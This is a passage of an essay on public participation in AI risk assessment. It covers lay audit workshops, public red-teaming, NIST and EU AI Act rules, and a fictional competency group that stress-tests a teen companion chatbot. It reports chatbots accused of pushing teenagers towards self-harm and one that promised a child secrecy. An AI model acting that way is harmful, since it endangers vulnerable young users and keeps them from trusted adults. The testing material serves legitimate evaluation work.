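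*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a first series of workshops on SPARRA, a system Scotland's health service uses to estimate a patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. The researchers chose 12 people aged 20 to 74 from 96 volunteers, giving priority to those from under-represented groups. The participants met for three two-hour workshops in late 2024 and received £40 for each. Ten came to the second workshop and nine to the third.

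At the first workshop, participants considered whom SPARRA might affect, and the facilitators turned their answers into a list of seven harms. At the second, participants rated how likely and how serious each harm was. Most of the ratings were close together, but the harm that clearly came first was that SPARRA would give inaccurate scores to patients with little access to resources, which would delay their diagnoses. Participants assumed that the system would hold less information about these patients.

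The volunteers found it much harder to work out how to test for this. One suggestion was to compare average scores between patients with low access to resources and everyone else, using income or employment status as a rough guide to access. But the data behind SPARRA includes neither, so nobody could check for this plausible harm without collecting more data.

The proposed test also had a flaw. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the patients with low access will need emergency treatment, compared with 10% of the others. If SPARRA gave both groups an average score of 10%, it would pass the test while underestimating the low-access patients' risk by half. A perfectly accurate system would fail because its average scores would differ between the groups. A better test would compare each group's scores with the share of its patients who later went into hospital. A statistician would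 probably have noticed this flaw, but might not have thought of the harm alone.

By 2026, the project had worked with 17 people, including patient representatives, teachers and parents, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). They also examined the School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses how children aged five to nine speak, to help psychologists understand their bonds with their carers. Participants had several requests for future audits:

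- They wanted affected people to take part from the design stage onwards, and not only once a system was finished.
- They wanted a clear explanation of what the system was for and who was running the audit. The residents of Pickering had also wanted to know whom the scientists worked for.
- They wanted to record benefits as well as harms. The researchers had originally concentrated on harms.
- They wanted a third option besides "pass" and "fail" for effects that were hard to classify.
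- They wanted step-by-step help with measurement, including examples of measures that other people had used.

Eva Fringi, one of the researchers, said participants sometimes raised problems that the developers didn't seem to have considered. This is the closest the project comes to showing that lay auditors found something new. But "didn't seem to" is cautious, and the university's account does not list the developers' concerns beside the volunteers'. A simple check would be to have the developers list every harm they can think of before the volunteers meet, then compare that list with the volunteers' concerns.

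### Agreeing with experts

A larger study, *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), examined whether lay people can tell a more dangerous system from a less dangerous one. The researchers recruited people online to assess 13 uses of AI in public services, including housing allocation and the detection of immigration fraud. The abstract reports 110 participants, but the methods section reports 130. Each participant read descriptions of up to three systems and rated from 1 to 5 how risky a mistake would be. They also said whom the system might harm and which group its designers should focus on to limit bias.

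Participants distinguished between the systems. They gave immigration fraud detection an average of 4.33 and a system for finding sex differences in the safety of opioid drugs 4.20, compared with 3.29 for monitoring students' performance and 3.20 for improving renewable energy output. This order is sensible, since a mistaken accusation of immigration fraud can harm a person much more than a slight loss of output from a wind farm.

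Jackson and colleagues conclude that these ratings were in line with expert judgements of severity, but the "experts" were the researchers themselves. They had rated each system on how likely it was to do disproportionate harm, how vulnerable the people affected were and how serious the consequences would be. The researchers had also trained the participants. Before starting, participants watched a video about bias in AI and had to answer two questions about it correctly to continue. They then saw how a fictional social worker would assess a hiring system. Their agreement with the researchers therefore shows that people can learn to apply a particular way of thinking about harm. Finding out whether they agree with independent specialists would require asking such specialists to rate the systems too.

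Participants also differed widely in how worried they were overall. Differences between the systems explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Adding differences between people raised this to about 44%, so the ratings depended more on the rater than on the system. Someone who gave one system a high score tended to give the others high scores too. This is a reason not to rely on the level of risk that a small panel chooses, because a few habitually anxious or relaxed members could shift it. A panel's ranking of several systems is probably more reliable, provided that every member rates all of them.

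People's views about fairness depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Nine in ten participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet almost half also agreed that algorithms should pursue only their main goals, whatever people might need. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may not have been sure what a "main goal" was. In a group discussion, participants could have asked what the term meant.

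The study also found that participants who noticed a bias, and could name the groups it might harm, did not necessarily choose to give those groups priority in the system's design. An organiser who collected only a list of affected groups would therefore not know which ones participants most wanted to protect.

Participants read descriptions of the systems rather than using them, so they had little chance of discovering a fault. Users of real systems have found many, and Jackson and colleagues cite cases in which ordinary people uncovered serious flaws in search engines, review sites and translation tools after their release. Those users added something new, since the companies had either missed the flaws or left them in place. But these cases are successes that became known, and nobody has counted the users who looked for a fault and found nothing, or who reported one that was not real.

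### Red-teaming in public

Some organisers have tried to make this kind of discovery less haphazard. In 2021, for example, Twitter held a public competition to find biases in its image-cropping algorithm. Public red-teaming uses testers from outside the AI developer, often with many of them trying out chatbots at a single event.

This approach suits the first step of a risk assessment, identifying possible failures, better than the second, estimating how likely they are. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and a large and varied crowd will try things that a small team of engineers would not. But it is weak evidence of how often the failure will happen in ordinary use. Suppose 500 visitors each try 20 times to get a chatbot to invent a criminal record for a real person, and 300 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. That 3% rate comes from people who were trying to cause the failure,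 so the rate in everyday conversations could be far lower. It could also be higher for some users, such as people whose names resemble those of criminals, if none of them came to the event.

*Experimental Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, examines the public's role at these events and distinguishes instrumental from deliberative feedback. Visitors give instrumental feedback when they supply a developer with examples of failure. Deliberation would also involve discussing what should count as a failure and what should be done about it. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide might pass a developer's safety test, but someone who has lost a relative to suicide might think the refusal harmful.

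The essay connects this to an American argument of the 1920s between the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann thought most citizens lacked the time and knowledge to direct policy and should mainly judge whether those in charge were following fair rules. Dewey thought experts could not know which problems needed solving unless the people affected discussed them together. An event that only collects attacks gives the public an even smaller role than Lippmann proposed, because visitors find faults but do not judge how the company deals with them.

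A competency group would be closer to Dewey's view, but it would be much slower, and a dozen people cannot try as many attacks as several hundred. A crowd could find failures, and a competency group could then investigate which of them matter and why they happen.

### Measuring the right thing

Matias and Price (2025) make the fullest argument that the public can improve the technical side of AI assessment, in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses data on human rights abuses. They wrote the paper because they had met many scientists who thought public involvement was morally right but feared it would make the science worse.

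HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) sets out five parts of an evaluation in which Matias and Price think the public can help:

- **Equipoise.** People who disagree about a system, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. An agency and a claimants' group might agree before a trial what result would lead the agency to withdraw the fraud tool.
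- **Measurement.** People who know the setting can point out when a number is a poor substitute for what matters. Health costs are easy to track, for instance, but they can fall because patients have stopped going to the doctor.
- **Explanation.** People can help work out why a system produces the results it does.
- **Inference.** People can help correct conclusions drawn from biased data. HRDAG's example is its work with the American Civil Liberties Union on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in the child welfare system in part of Pennsylvania. They found that the tool unfairly placed certain families in the high-risk category.
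- **Interpretation.** Affected communities can help explain what the findings mean in practice.

The clearest example of better measurement comes from Chicago. The city's police department used to publish only summaries of complaints against its officers. In 2020 a judge ordered it to release the text of the complaints, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation. Price reports in HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) that hundreds of volunteers then met in reading groups and sorted some of the complaints into categories. Data scientists trained a machine-learning model on the volunteers' work and used it to sort the rest.

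The volunteers found that the department had often made complaints seem less serious. Incidents that they classed as sexual assault or rape appeared in its summaries as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search. They also noticed many complaints that the police had failed to respond to missing-person reports. Two researchers followed this up with an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

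This is strong evidence that lay people can find something new. It also shows how a measurement error can get into an AI system without any fault in the software. If the data scientists had trained their model on the department's categories, it would probably have learned to call some sexual assaults inappropriate searches. It would still have looked accurate, because they would have checked it against the same categories. The fraud tool could have the same problem if its training data counted every stopped payment as fraud, including those that claimants won back on appeal.

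However, the volunteers in Chicago were examining police records, not assessing the risks of an AI system. The AI model was a tool for examining the records on a larger scale. The case supports involving people in deciding what data means, which is only part of a risk assessment. It also relied on hundreds of readers, whereas a competency group of a dozen would have to check a sample.

Price's newsletter concludes that "public participation improves the science of AI". The article is more modest. Matias and Price call it a perspective, and they combine a review of earlier research with examples, including their own projects. These show ways public involvement has helped, but estimating how often it helps would also require counting the projects in which volunteers found nothing or introduced new errors. HRDAG's summary says the article also discusses possible pitfalls.

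### From finding a problem to fixing it

Health care has some of the most active research on participation in AI, but reviews have found little about how participation affects safety. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* examines studies of AI and other digital tools for cancer care. Few of these studies evaluated fairness, transparency, accountability or trust. Most measured whether people found a tool usable, acceptable or useful, and there was limited evidence that participants had influenced decisions about safety or accountability. Participants also had little involvement in choosing training data or validating models, where they might have noticed a bias. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which reviews tools that help clinicians make decisions, found that most studies treated participation in similarly practical terms, such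 as usability testing.

Usability affects safety, since a nurse who misreads a confusing screen can hurt someone. But a biased system can be easy to use and still harm patients who may never see the screen.

AI practitioners in other fields also involve users much more often than other affected people. In a survey for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 58% of them said they had involved typical users and 23% had involved specialists in the field where the system would be used. Only 11% had involved people who were affected by the system but did not use it, although 32% said their system affected such people. At most, then, about a third of those who knew their system affected non-users had involved any. Benefits claimants would be among these neglected non-users.

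The most common ways of involving outsiders were testing prototypes (42%) and usability testing (41%). Developers have usually decided what the system will predict and which data it will use before there is a prototype to test. A claimant could still say that a form was confusing, but it would be late to object that the agency was measuring the wrong thing. Even people who take part in an audit may have trouble getting a fault fixed. *WeAudit* (2025), on involving users in audits of generative AI, draws attention to the unequal power between users and the practitioners who receive their reports.

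None of these studies compared an assessment by specialists alone with a mixed group's assessment of the same AI system, and then followed the system to see which assessment better predicted harm or led to less of it. So they give no direct evidence that including lay people in an assessment makes an AI system safer. SPARRA would be a good system for such a comparison, because the health service eventually learns which patients needed emergency treatment. Researchers could check whether the scores were less accurate for the patients the volunteers were worried about, but they would first have to collect the income or employment data the volunteers asked for.

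## How much say do affected people have over AI risk decisions today?

People who help to examine an AI system may find a serious fault and still have no way to get it fixed. Their influence depends on what the agency or company has to do with their views. Claimants could have any of four levels of influence over the welfare agency's fraud tool:

| Level | What the agency does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
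| Being informed | Tells claimants that it scores their claims and how often the score is wrong | The agency |
| Being consulted | Asks for claimants' views before choosing the score that triggers a check | The agency, which can ignore the answers |
| Sharing the decision | Gives claimants votes on the board that chooses the score | The agency and the claimants together |
| Holding a veto | Uses the tool only if claimants' representatives agree | Either side can stop the tool |

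A voting rule can determine whether affected people share a decision or hold a veto over it. Suppose claimants have three of the nine seats on a board. If a proposal needs five votes to pass, the other six members can outvote them, but if it needs seven, the three claimants can block it by voting together.

This scale simplifies the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, described in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version for data and AI with five levels: informing, consulting, involving, collaborating and empowering.

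A higher level of participation is not always better. Claimants with a veto could block a tool that made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did alone. But power does seem to matter. Newig and colleagues found that delegating power to participants was the most stable predictor of greener environmental decisions.

Most public involvement in AI is at the first two levels, and many people are not involved even at the first. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both houses of the British Parliament, finds that people often do not know that AI is being used in ways that affect them. A claimant who has never heard of the fraud score cannot challenge it and is unlikely to volunteer for a panel about it.

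### What the rules require

The best-known American guidance is voluntary. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST wants organisations to bring "diverse and multidisciplinary perspectives" to all four, and suggests that some of these could come from "AI actors" outside the organisation.

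NIST takes its definition of "AI actors" from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries: "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". Read literally, this includes the welfare agency and the tool's supplier but not a claimant whose payment stops. *MAP-5.2* from myctrl.tools reproduces the provision that organisations should have staff and procedures for "regular engagement with relevant AI actors".

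NIST's supporting material comes closer to including claimants. NIST suggests that organisations act on feedback from "end users and potentially impacted communities". It also expects wider input to help organisations understand a system's setting, though only "when properly resourced". An agency could satisfy most of this with a feedback form, and the framework carries no penalty for doing nothing.

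NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear whether the revised version will keep the advice about diverse perspectives. NIST could keep the substance of that advice by asking organisations to consult people who know different things about a system.

The European Union has gone further and made assessment compulsory for some organisations. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, they must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or insurance risk. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect,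 what risks it poses to those people's rights, and how humans will oversee it. The fraud tool would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits.

But Article 27 does not require the agency to speak to any of the people it lists as affected. The Act's preamble says only that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the groups concerned. A preamble helps courts to interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. An official could therefore name single parents as an affected group, describe the risks they face and finish the assessment without speaking to any of them.

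The duty does not apply yet, either. In July 2026 the EU published amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by Cuatrecasas, another law firm. Those sections also contain the duty to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Being told is the lowest level of influence, and in this respect the EU has postponed even that.

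Campaigners see the result as a partial defeat. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the rights assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. However, organisations may refer to their existing data-protection assessments for parts of it, and EDRi worries that this could narrow the assessment to privacy. For example, a data-protection officer might confirm that the agency stores claimants' records securely but overlook the unpaid rent. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, criticises the EU in *AI Omnibus* for making such large changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation.

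The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, gives participation more prominence. In November 2024 its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stakeholder engagement is one of the method's four parts, along with analysing the context, assessing the risks and planning how to reduce them. But HUDERIA is guidance and not legally binding, and an organisation that follows it still makes the final decision.

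### What companies have done

For *Going public*, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that companies involved the public only in scattered projects, which gave participants "no decision-making power" and had little lasting effect. The researchers recruited many interviewees for their existing interest in participatory or responsible AI, so participation may have been even rarer elsewhere. The interviews began before the release of ChatGPT, so they describe an earlier period.

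The larger companies have run several exercises since then. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to consider the Collective Intelligence Project's ranking of AI risks, but not to act on it. The same year, Anthropic and the Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used to train its Claude 3 models. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed the document in some places where the two differed, and declined or postponed other changes.

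These consultations led the companies to change the rules for their models. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. Participants did not vote on whether to release a model, or on how much risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon was acceptable. There seems to be no public example of a company delaying, restricting or cancelling a release on the advice of a public panel. Such a case could exist without outsiders knowing, since Groves and colleagues found that companies had no incentive to be open about their use of participation.

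Claudia Chwalisz, who leads DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, made similar criticisms in a speech summarised in the organisation's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She called the exercises at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta important building blocks, but said that the companies still control the agenda and the public only advises. Some exercises took place only online, used narrow samples or excluded people who knew nothing about AI. This exclusion is a particular problem for risk assessment, because AI may cause people who have never used a chatbot to lose a job or a benefit payment.

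Staff who want to involve the public also have to persuade their employers. Partnership on AI (2025), a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups, lists consumer trust and the personal commitment of a company's researchers among the reasons it might agree. It advises staff to look for common ground between the company's incentives and the benefits of public input. The advice is practical, but a company that wants trust can count an exercise as a success if it makes people feel better about the product, even if the product stays the same.

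### Public panels in Britain

British organisers have given members of the public more time to learn about AI than most company exercises do. The People's Panel on AI met for a week in 2023, alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Its members came from across England, questioned experts and attended public events about AI. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that they recommended a global governing body made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, and a system for governing AI in Britain that included citizens.

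Some of them later joined the public advisory panel of Public Voices in AI, which ran from 2024 to 2025 as part of the research programme Responsible AI UK. Five of the panel's members wrote Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts*. They included a full-time carer, a retired librarian who now works in a café, and a consultant who designs war games, and they described themselves as "experts in our own lives". They wanted the government to educate the public about AI, and wanted engineers and managers to think through the consequences of design decisions with the people affected. They were especially worried about schools adopting AI without enough thought about young learners.

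Members who return to the subject over two years can build up knowledge that a one-day workshop cannot give them. Some of the panel became more optimistic about AI and others more concerned, so the programme does not seem to have steered them all towards one view. But they advised researchers, who could not change government policy or a company's product. The programme has since ended. The panel's most tangible result was a cartoon strip explaining AI, which members helped researchers design.

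The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) includes among its leading recommendations a standing citizens' assembly on AI, which would make public involvement permanent. In March 2026 the university brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public for a day. They sat at 13 tables, listened to experts and wrote policy proposals on cards, which facilitators grouped to show where agreement was strongest. Several tables independently called for a standing assembly.

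The event was a gathering of stakeholders and not itself a citizens' assembly, because the organisers did not choose participants by lottery. The university does not say how many came as ordinary members of the public. It also wrote the 16 recommendations, which it describes as "shaped by" the discussions and not as a verbatim record. In one, it names itself as the assembly's institutional partner, and in another it asks for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which it hosts. The university has relevant expertise in both cases, but it would also benefit if these recommendations were adopted.

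The person writing the report can matter a lot, as the discussion of health data shows. Some participants questioned whether companies should have any access to patients' records, and the discussion reached no firm conclusion. The university reports this disagreement but recommends developing better mechanisms and guidance for commercial access, provided that the access also benefits society and science. The list of recommendations does not mention that a ban on commercial access had come up.

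The proposed assembly would give "the people most affected by AI decisions" a continuing role. A lottery that mirrors the population may not achieve this, because it selects few people from any small group, such as claimants whom a fraud tool has wrongly flagged. The organisers would have to recruit extra members from such groups or hear from them as witnesses. The university does not propose making the assembly's recommendations binding on ministers, so the assembly would be a permanent form of consultation.

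The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* supports its case for an assembly with a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. However, people who feel excluded do not necessarily ask for an assembly. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records a parliamentary petition for an assembly whose recommendations the government would have to carry out in full. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. The petition put no pressure on ministers, but it is weak evidence of what the public wants because few people may have heard of it.

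### The British government's position

Neither the British nor the Scottish government appears to have replied to the Edinburgh proposal. The British government has set out its own plans, most recently in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November. In it, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for an international agreement under which "governments and the public are told about the risks" and independent experts can check how developers manage them. He said that "elected governments serving the public" should decide, and did not mention a citizens' assembly.

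The government is also reviewing when the law requires it to consult people. On 26 March 2026, the day of the Edinburgh event, the Cabinet Office issued a press release titled "Ministers rip up consultation culture". According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Consultation* (2026), when a member of Parliament later asked about the role of AI in this review, the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds replied that officials were using AI tools to find legal requirements to consult, but that ministers would make the decisions. Removing an outdated requirement may do no harm, but consultation is the highest level of influence most people currently have over AI, and without a legal duty officials can choose whether to consult.

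Local government may offer affected people more influence. DemNext cites more than 150 documented examples of "AI localism" around the world, including cities that assess the effects of their own algorithms and involve residents in decisions about AI in local services. A council can cancel a contract for a fraud tool, and voters can remove the councillors who signed it. But neither the council nor its voters have comparable power over the general-purpose model the supplier may have built the tool on.

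### Consultation without power

Critics object to the limited effect of these exercises, and also argue that an organisation can use consultation to make a decision look legitimate while keeping all the power. For example, a company that had surveyed a thousand people could cite the survey to answer its opponents, even if it had ignored most of the responses.

Mona Sloane and colleagues, as summarised by Groves and colleagues, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work is very common in AI, though few people would call it democratic participation. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ImageNet, an influential collection of roughly 14 million pictures used to train and test image-recognition systems. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped to check the pictures, but they had no say in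 how the collection was used.

Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, use "participation-washing" to mean calling something participation when it is not, running participation badly, or using participants' voices to support a decision already made. They compare the last practice to British colonial rule in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs and so claimed local consent for their own rules. The comparison is extreme when applied to a survey about chatbots, but it shows that involving local people can strengthen those already in charge.

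Arnstein warned that participation without a redistribution of power allows powerholders to claim "that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. The history of workplace technology supports this point. In the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian researchers helped workers and their unions understand new technology so that they could negotiate with employers over its use. Large American companies adopted similar methods of involving workers in design, but they did so to make better office products at lower cost, not to increase workers' bargaining power.

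One test of a participation exercise is whether different answers from participants could have led to a different decision. Suppose the welfare agency has already signed a five-year contract for the fraud tool and asks claimants only whether the warning letter should be blue or white. Their answers can change the letter but not the risk. If the agency instead consults claimants before it signs, and has set aside money for extra caseworkers in case it drops the tool, they have a real chance of changing the outcome. By this standard, OpenAI's and Anthropic's exercises gave participants some influence over how models behave, but none over whether to build or release them.

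Consultation can still be useful despite the critics' argument. People with no formal power can discover a fault that embarrasses an agency into acting, or give a sympathetic official the evidence to win an internal argument. The danger is greatest when an organisation treats consultation as a substitute for regulation, appeals or elections, which is also one of the concerns Birhane and colleagues raise.

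### The organisers' defence

Organisers have practical reasons for stopping at consultation. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed said participation was expensive and demanding, and some worried about exploiting those who took part. Interviewees also found participation hard to organise without a clear context. A welfare agency knows who its claimants are, but a company that makes a general-purpose model may not know which hospitals, schools or employers will use it, so it cannot easily tell whose views it needs.

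The year of research at Pickering cost less than £110,000. That would be a serious expense for a small council but a minor one for a company building the most capable AI models, so the company has less excuse for not involving affected people. Paying participants properly would reduce the risk of exploiting them.

Speed is a harder problem. A company may have only a few weeks between a model's final tests and its planned release, and a competitor may release first. Recruiting and teaching a new panel in that time would be difficult, although the People's Panel reached its recommendations in a week. A standing panel would save most of this time because its members would already know the subject, but the company would still face commercial pressure to ignore an inconvenient answer.

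Companies also have information that they cannot safely publish. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack could help a criminal do the same. This risk is a reason to limit what participants see or repeat, but not necessarily to exclude them. A few members of the public could see confidential data on terms like METR's, with the company free to redact what they publish. However, they could not then fully explain their conclusions to the people they were supposed to help.

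The best argument against giving a panel a veto is that its members would not be accountable for their decisions. Taxpayers could not vote out a dozen volunteers who blocked a tool that would have caught serious fraud, and claimants could not sue them for approving a harmful one. Ministers and company directors can face voters, shareholders or courts. Members of the Public Voices in AI panel wanted "real dialogue" and did not ask for a veto. They also thought people should be free not to take part.

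An organiser could accept this argument and still offer more than most do now. The welfare agency could publish a list of open decisions before a consultation and its reasons for rejecting any recommendation afterwards. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for public agencies, has a section on "closing the loop", which usually means telling participants what happened to their advice. The welfare agency would still make the decision, but claimants could take its reasons to a councillor, a journalist or a judge.

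## How could a competency group assess an AI risk?

Nobody appears to have run a competency group on an AI risk or published a plan for one. The design below is therefore an untested proposal that combines the flood groups' methods with research on group judgement and AI audits. The nearest published idea is in *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts* (Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel, 2024), which observes that participation in AI usually means either debating possible harms or helping to design a system. It argues for a third kind, in which participants work out what is at stake in particular uses of AI.

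### What the flood groups relied on

The flood groups at Pickering and Uckfield had an ongoing dispute, a contested model, a shared place, many months of meetings, and scientists who were free to change their approach. Some of these conditions are easier to find for AI than others.

There are many disputes to choose from. In early 2026, Character.AI, an American company whose chatbots play friends, therapists and romantic partners, settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). In October, researchers found that ChatGPT's teen mode was too slow to tell parents about unsafe conversations (Klein, 2026, *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*).

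But not every dispute would suit a small group. Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026), in *A tale of two controversies*, asked experts which AI controversies had mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Canada between 2012 and 2022. Controversies about a particular use of AI, such as image recognition in a certain setting, tended to involve organised communities with a definite stake. Those about generative AI were spread across many subjects and involved the general public. A small group could discuss a question as broad as whether AI is bad for young people at length without learning anything, but it would have something specific to investigate if it asked whether its local schools should block a particular app.

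At Pickering, the contested model was a simulation of the river. The equivalent for a chatbot is the developer's safety test, which consists of trial conversations and rules for scoring the replies. A group can check this test by talking to the real chatbot thousands of times, whereas nobody could flood Pickering to check the simulation. But the group cannot experiment on teenagers in the same way to find out how the replies affect them.

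A shared place is harder to find. The clearest example is a data centre, because its neighbours live near the same site. *EJAI* (2026) asked ten people with no training in environmental justice to check a company's environmental claims against public data and make a recommendation about a hypothetical data centre expansion. Five of them also had an AI assistant. The tasks resemble part of a flood group's work, but the study was too small to measure how good the recommendations were, and it concerned the effects of a building rather than the behaviour of an AI system. A chatbot's users may live anywhere, but the teenagers of one town share schools, youth clubs and waiting lists for counselling, which may be enough to form a competency group around.

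A competency group needs time and scientists who can change their methods, and whether it gets them depends mostly on who pays the scientists. A university researcher can abandon a method after three months if the grant allows it. An employee of the AI developer has a release date to meet and may not be free to question the product, so an organiser would do better to start with academics.

### A fictional town and its chatbot

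The following case is fictional, including its figures, except where it cites real surveys and events.

A town of 20,000 people has 1,200 residents aged 13 to 17. At a school governors' meeting, a counsellor says pupils are confiding in a companion app instead of people they know. Some parents want the schools to block the app. Others say it is the only thing that calms their child at night. The app's developer responds that 98% of its test conversations contained no harmful reply.

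The dispute could concern many families. Pew Research Center (2026) found that, as of autumn 2025, 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. At that rate, 144 of the town's teenagers would have done so.

A nearby university offers to run a competency group. The organiser puts up notices in surgeries, libraries and games shops, and meets everyone who replies. Eight residents join five researchers. The residents are two eighteen-year-olds who used the app at school, a father who blames it for his daughter's withdrawal, a mother whose son it helped, a youth worker, a school counsellor, a volunteer on a night-time crisis line and a retired insurance assessor. The researchers are a language-model engineer, a clinical psychologist, a statistician, a sociologist and a specialist in online safety. All take part as individuals. The group can question the company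 and the parents' campaign, but neither has a seat.

Nobody under 18 joins, because the organiser decides it would be wrong to ask a fifteen-year-old to discuss self-harm for a year in front of neighbours and a school counsellor. This leaves out the people the dispute is about, so the youth worker holds separate sessions with younger users, with their parents' consent and a clinician on call. The group hears about these teenagers second-hand and relies on its eighteen-year-old members to object when an account sounds wrong.

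Members also agree to write their own test conversations instead of collecting real chat logs, because stored chats can later be put up for sale. During its bankruptcy, Character.AI tried to sell its users' data, and 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, as Harrison Dupré reports. The company later said the sale would exclude the accounts of users under 18, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *一度与GPT齐名的公司，差点把2100万个账户的隐私偷偷卖了* (2026). The town's group keeps its recordings on a password-protected website, as the flood groups did, according to *Competency Groups*.

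The university pays residents £20 an hour. At 60 hours each over the year, this costs £9,600.

### The first two meetings

In September, before anyone argues for a position, each member privately writes down how often they think the app gives a harmful reply, their reasons, and something the others may not know. Groups tend to discuss only what everyone already knows, and writing first helps prevent this. Members then show one another an object related to the dispute, such as a screenshot or a letter from school. The eighteen-year-olds explain that the app greets users by name and asks why they have been away.

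In November the group examines how the company arrived at its figure. The engineer explains that adult testers wrote conversations of ten messages each, that the chatbot started each one with no memory of the user, and that contractors checked the replies against a list of forbidden content. Residents point out several gaps in the tests, including that teenagers may talk to the app for hours and that it remembers what they said last week. The crisis-line volunteer adds that callers in danger seldom say so and are more likely to say they are tired.

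The group also has to decide what counts as a harmful reply. The company's list covers instructions for self-harm, but not a reply that urges a child to keep secrets from a parent. Scorers may also need background knowledge to recognise harm. In a real test by a consumer organisation, a "therapist" chatbot on Character.AI promised that whatever the researcher shared would stay between the two of them, according to 凤凰网. A scorer checking only for dangerous advice would have passed that reply, but one who knew that a company can sell its users' conversations might not have. Members write a definition together and add a "disputed" category for replies they cannot agree on.

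### The test bench

Over the winter, the engineer builds a test bench, a program for repeating conversations with the chatbot under different settings. Like public red-teaming, it lets lay people look for failures, but it also lets them find out which setting makes the difference. In January, members use it as follows:

1. A member invents a user, such as a fifteen-year-old who has fallen out with friends and cannot sleep, and writes what that user would say.
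2. The member chooses the settings: the age the user gives, the character the chatbot plays, whether it remembers earlier conversations, and when it alerts a parent.
3. The program runs the conversation 100 times, because a chatbot can answer the same message in different ways.
4. Two other members, who cannot see the settings, score each conversation as harmful, harmless or disputed.
5. The member changes one setting and runs the conversation again.

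Suppose that 2 conversations in 100 go wrong when the chatbot has no memory, and 7 in 100 when it remembers two weeks of late-night talks. The statistician tells the father, who thinks this settles the matter, that a gap this size could easily be luck with only 100 runs of each, and asks for 1,000 of each. The members can't read that many, so they score a sample and use another AI model to score the rest, after checking how often its scores match theirs. This saves weeks, but the second model may miss the subtler harms that the residents noticed.

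### From 2% to 45%

The company counted conversations, but parents want to know about children. At the March meeting, the youth worker says that regular users open the app every night. This fits national figures, since more than one in four American teenagers use chatbots daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. A nightly user has about 30 conversations a month. If each has an independent 2% chance of containing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in a month is:

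1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%

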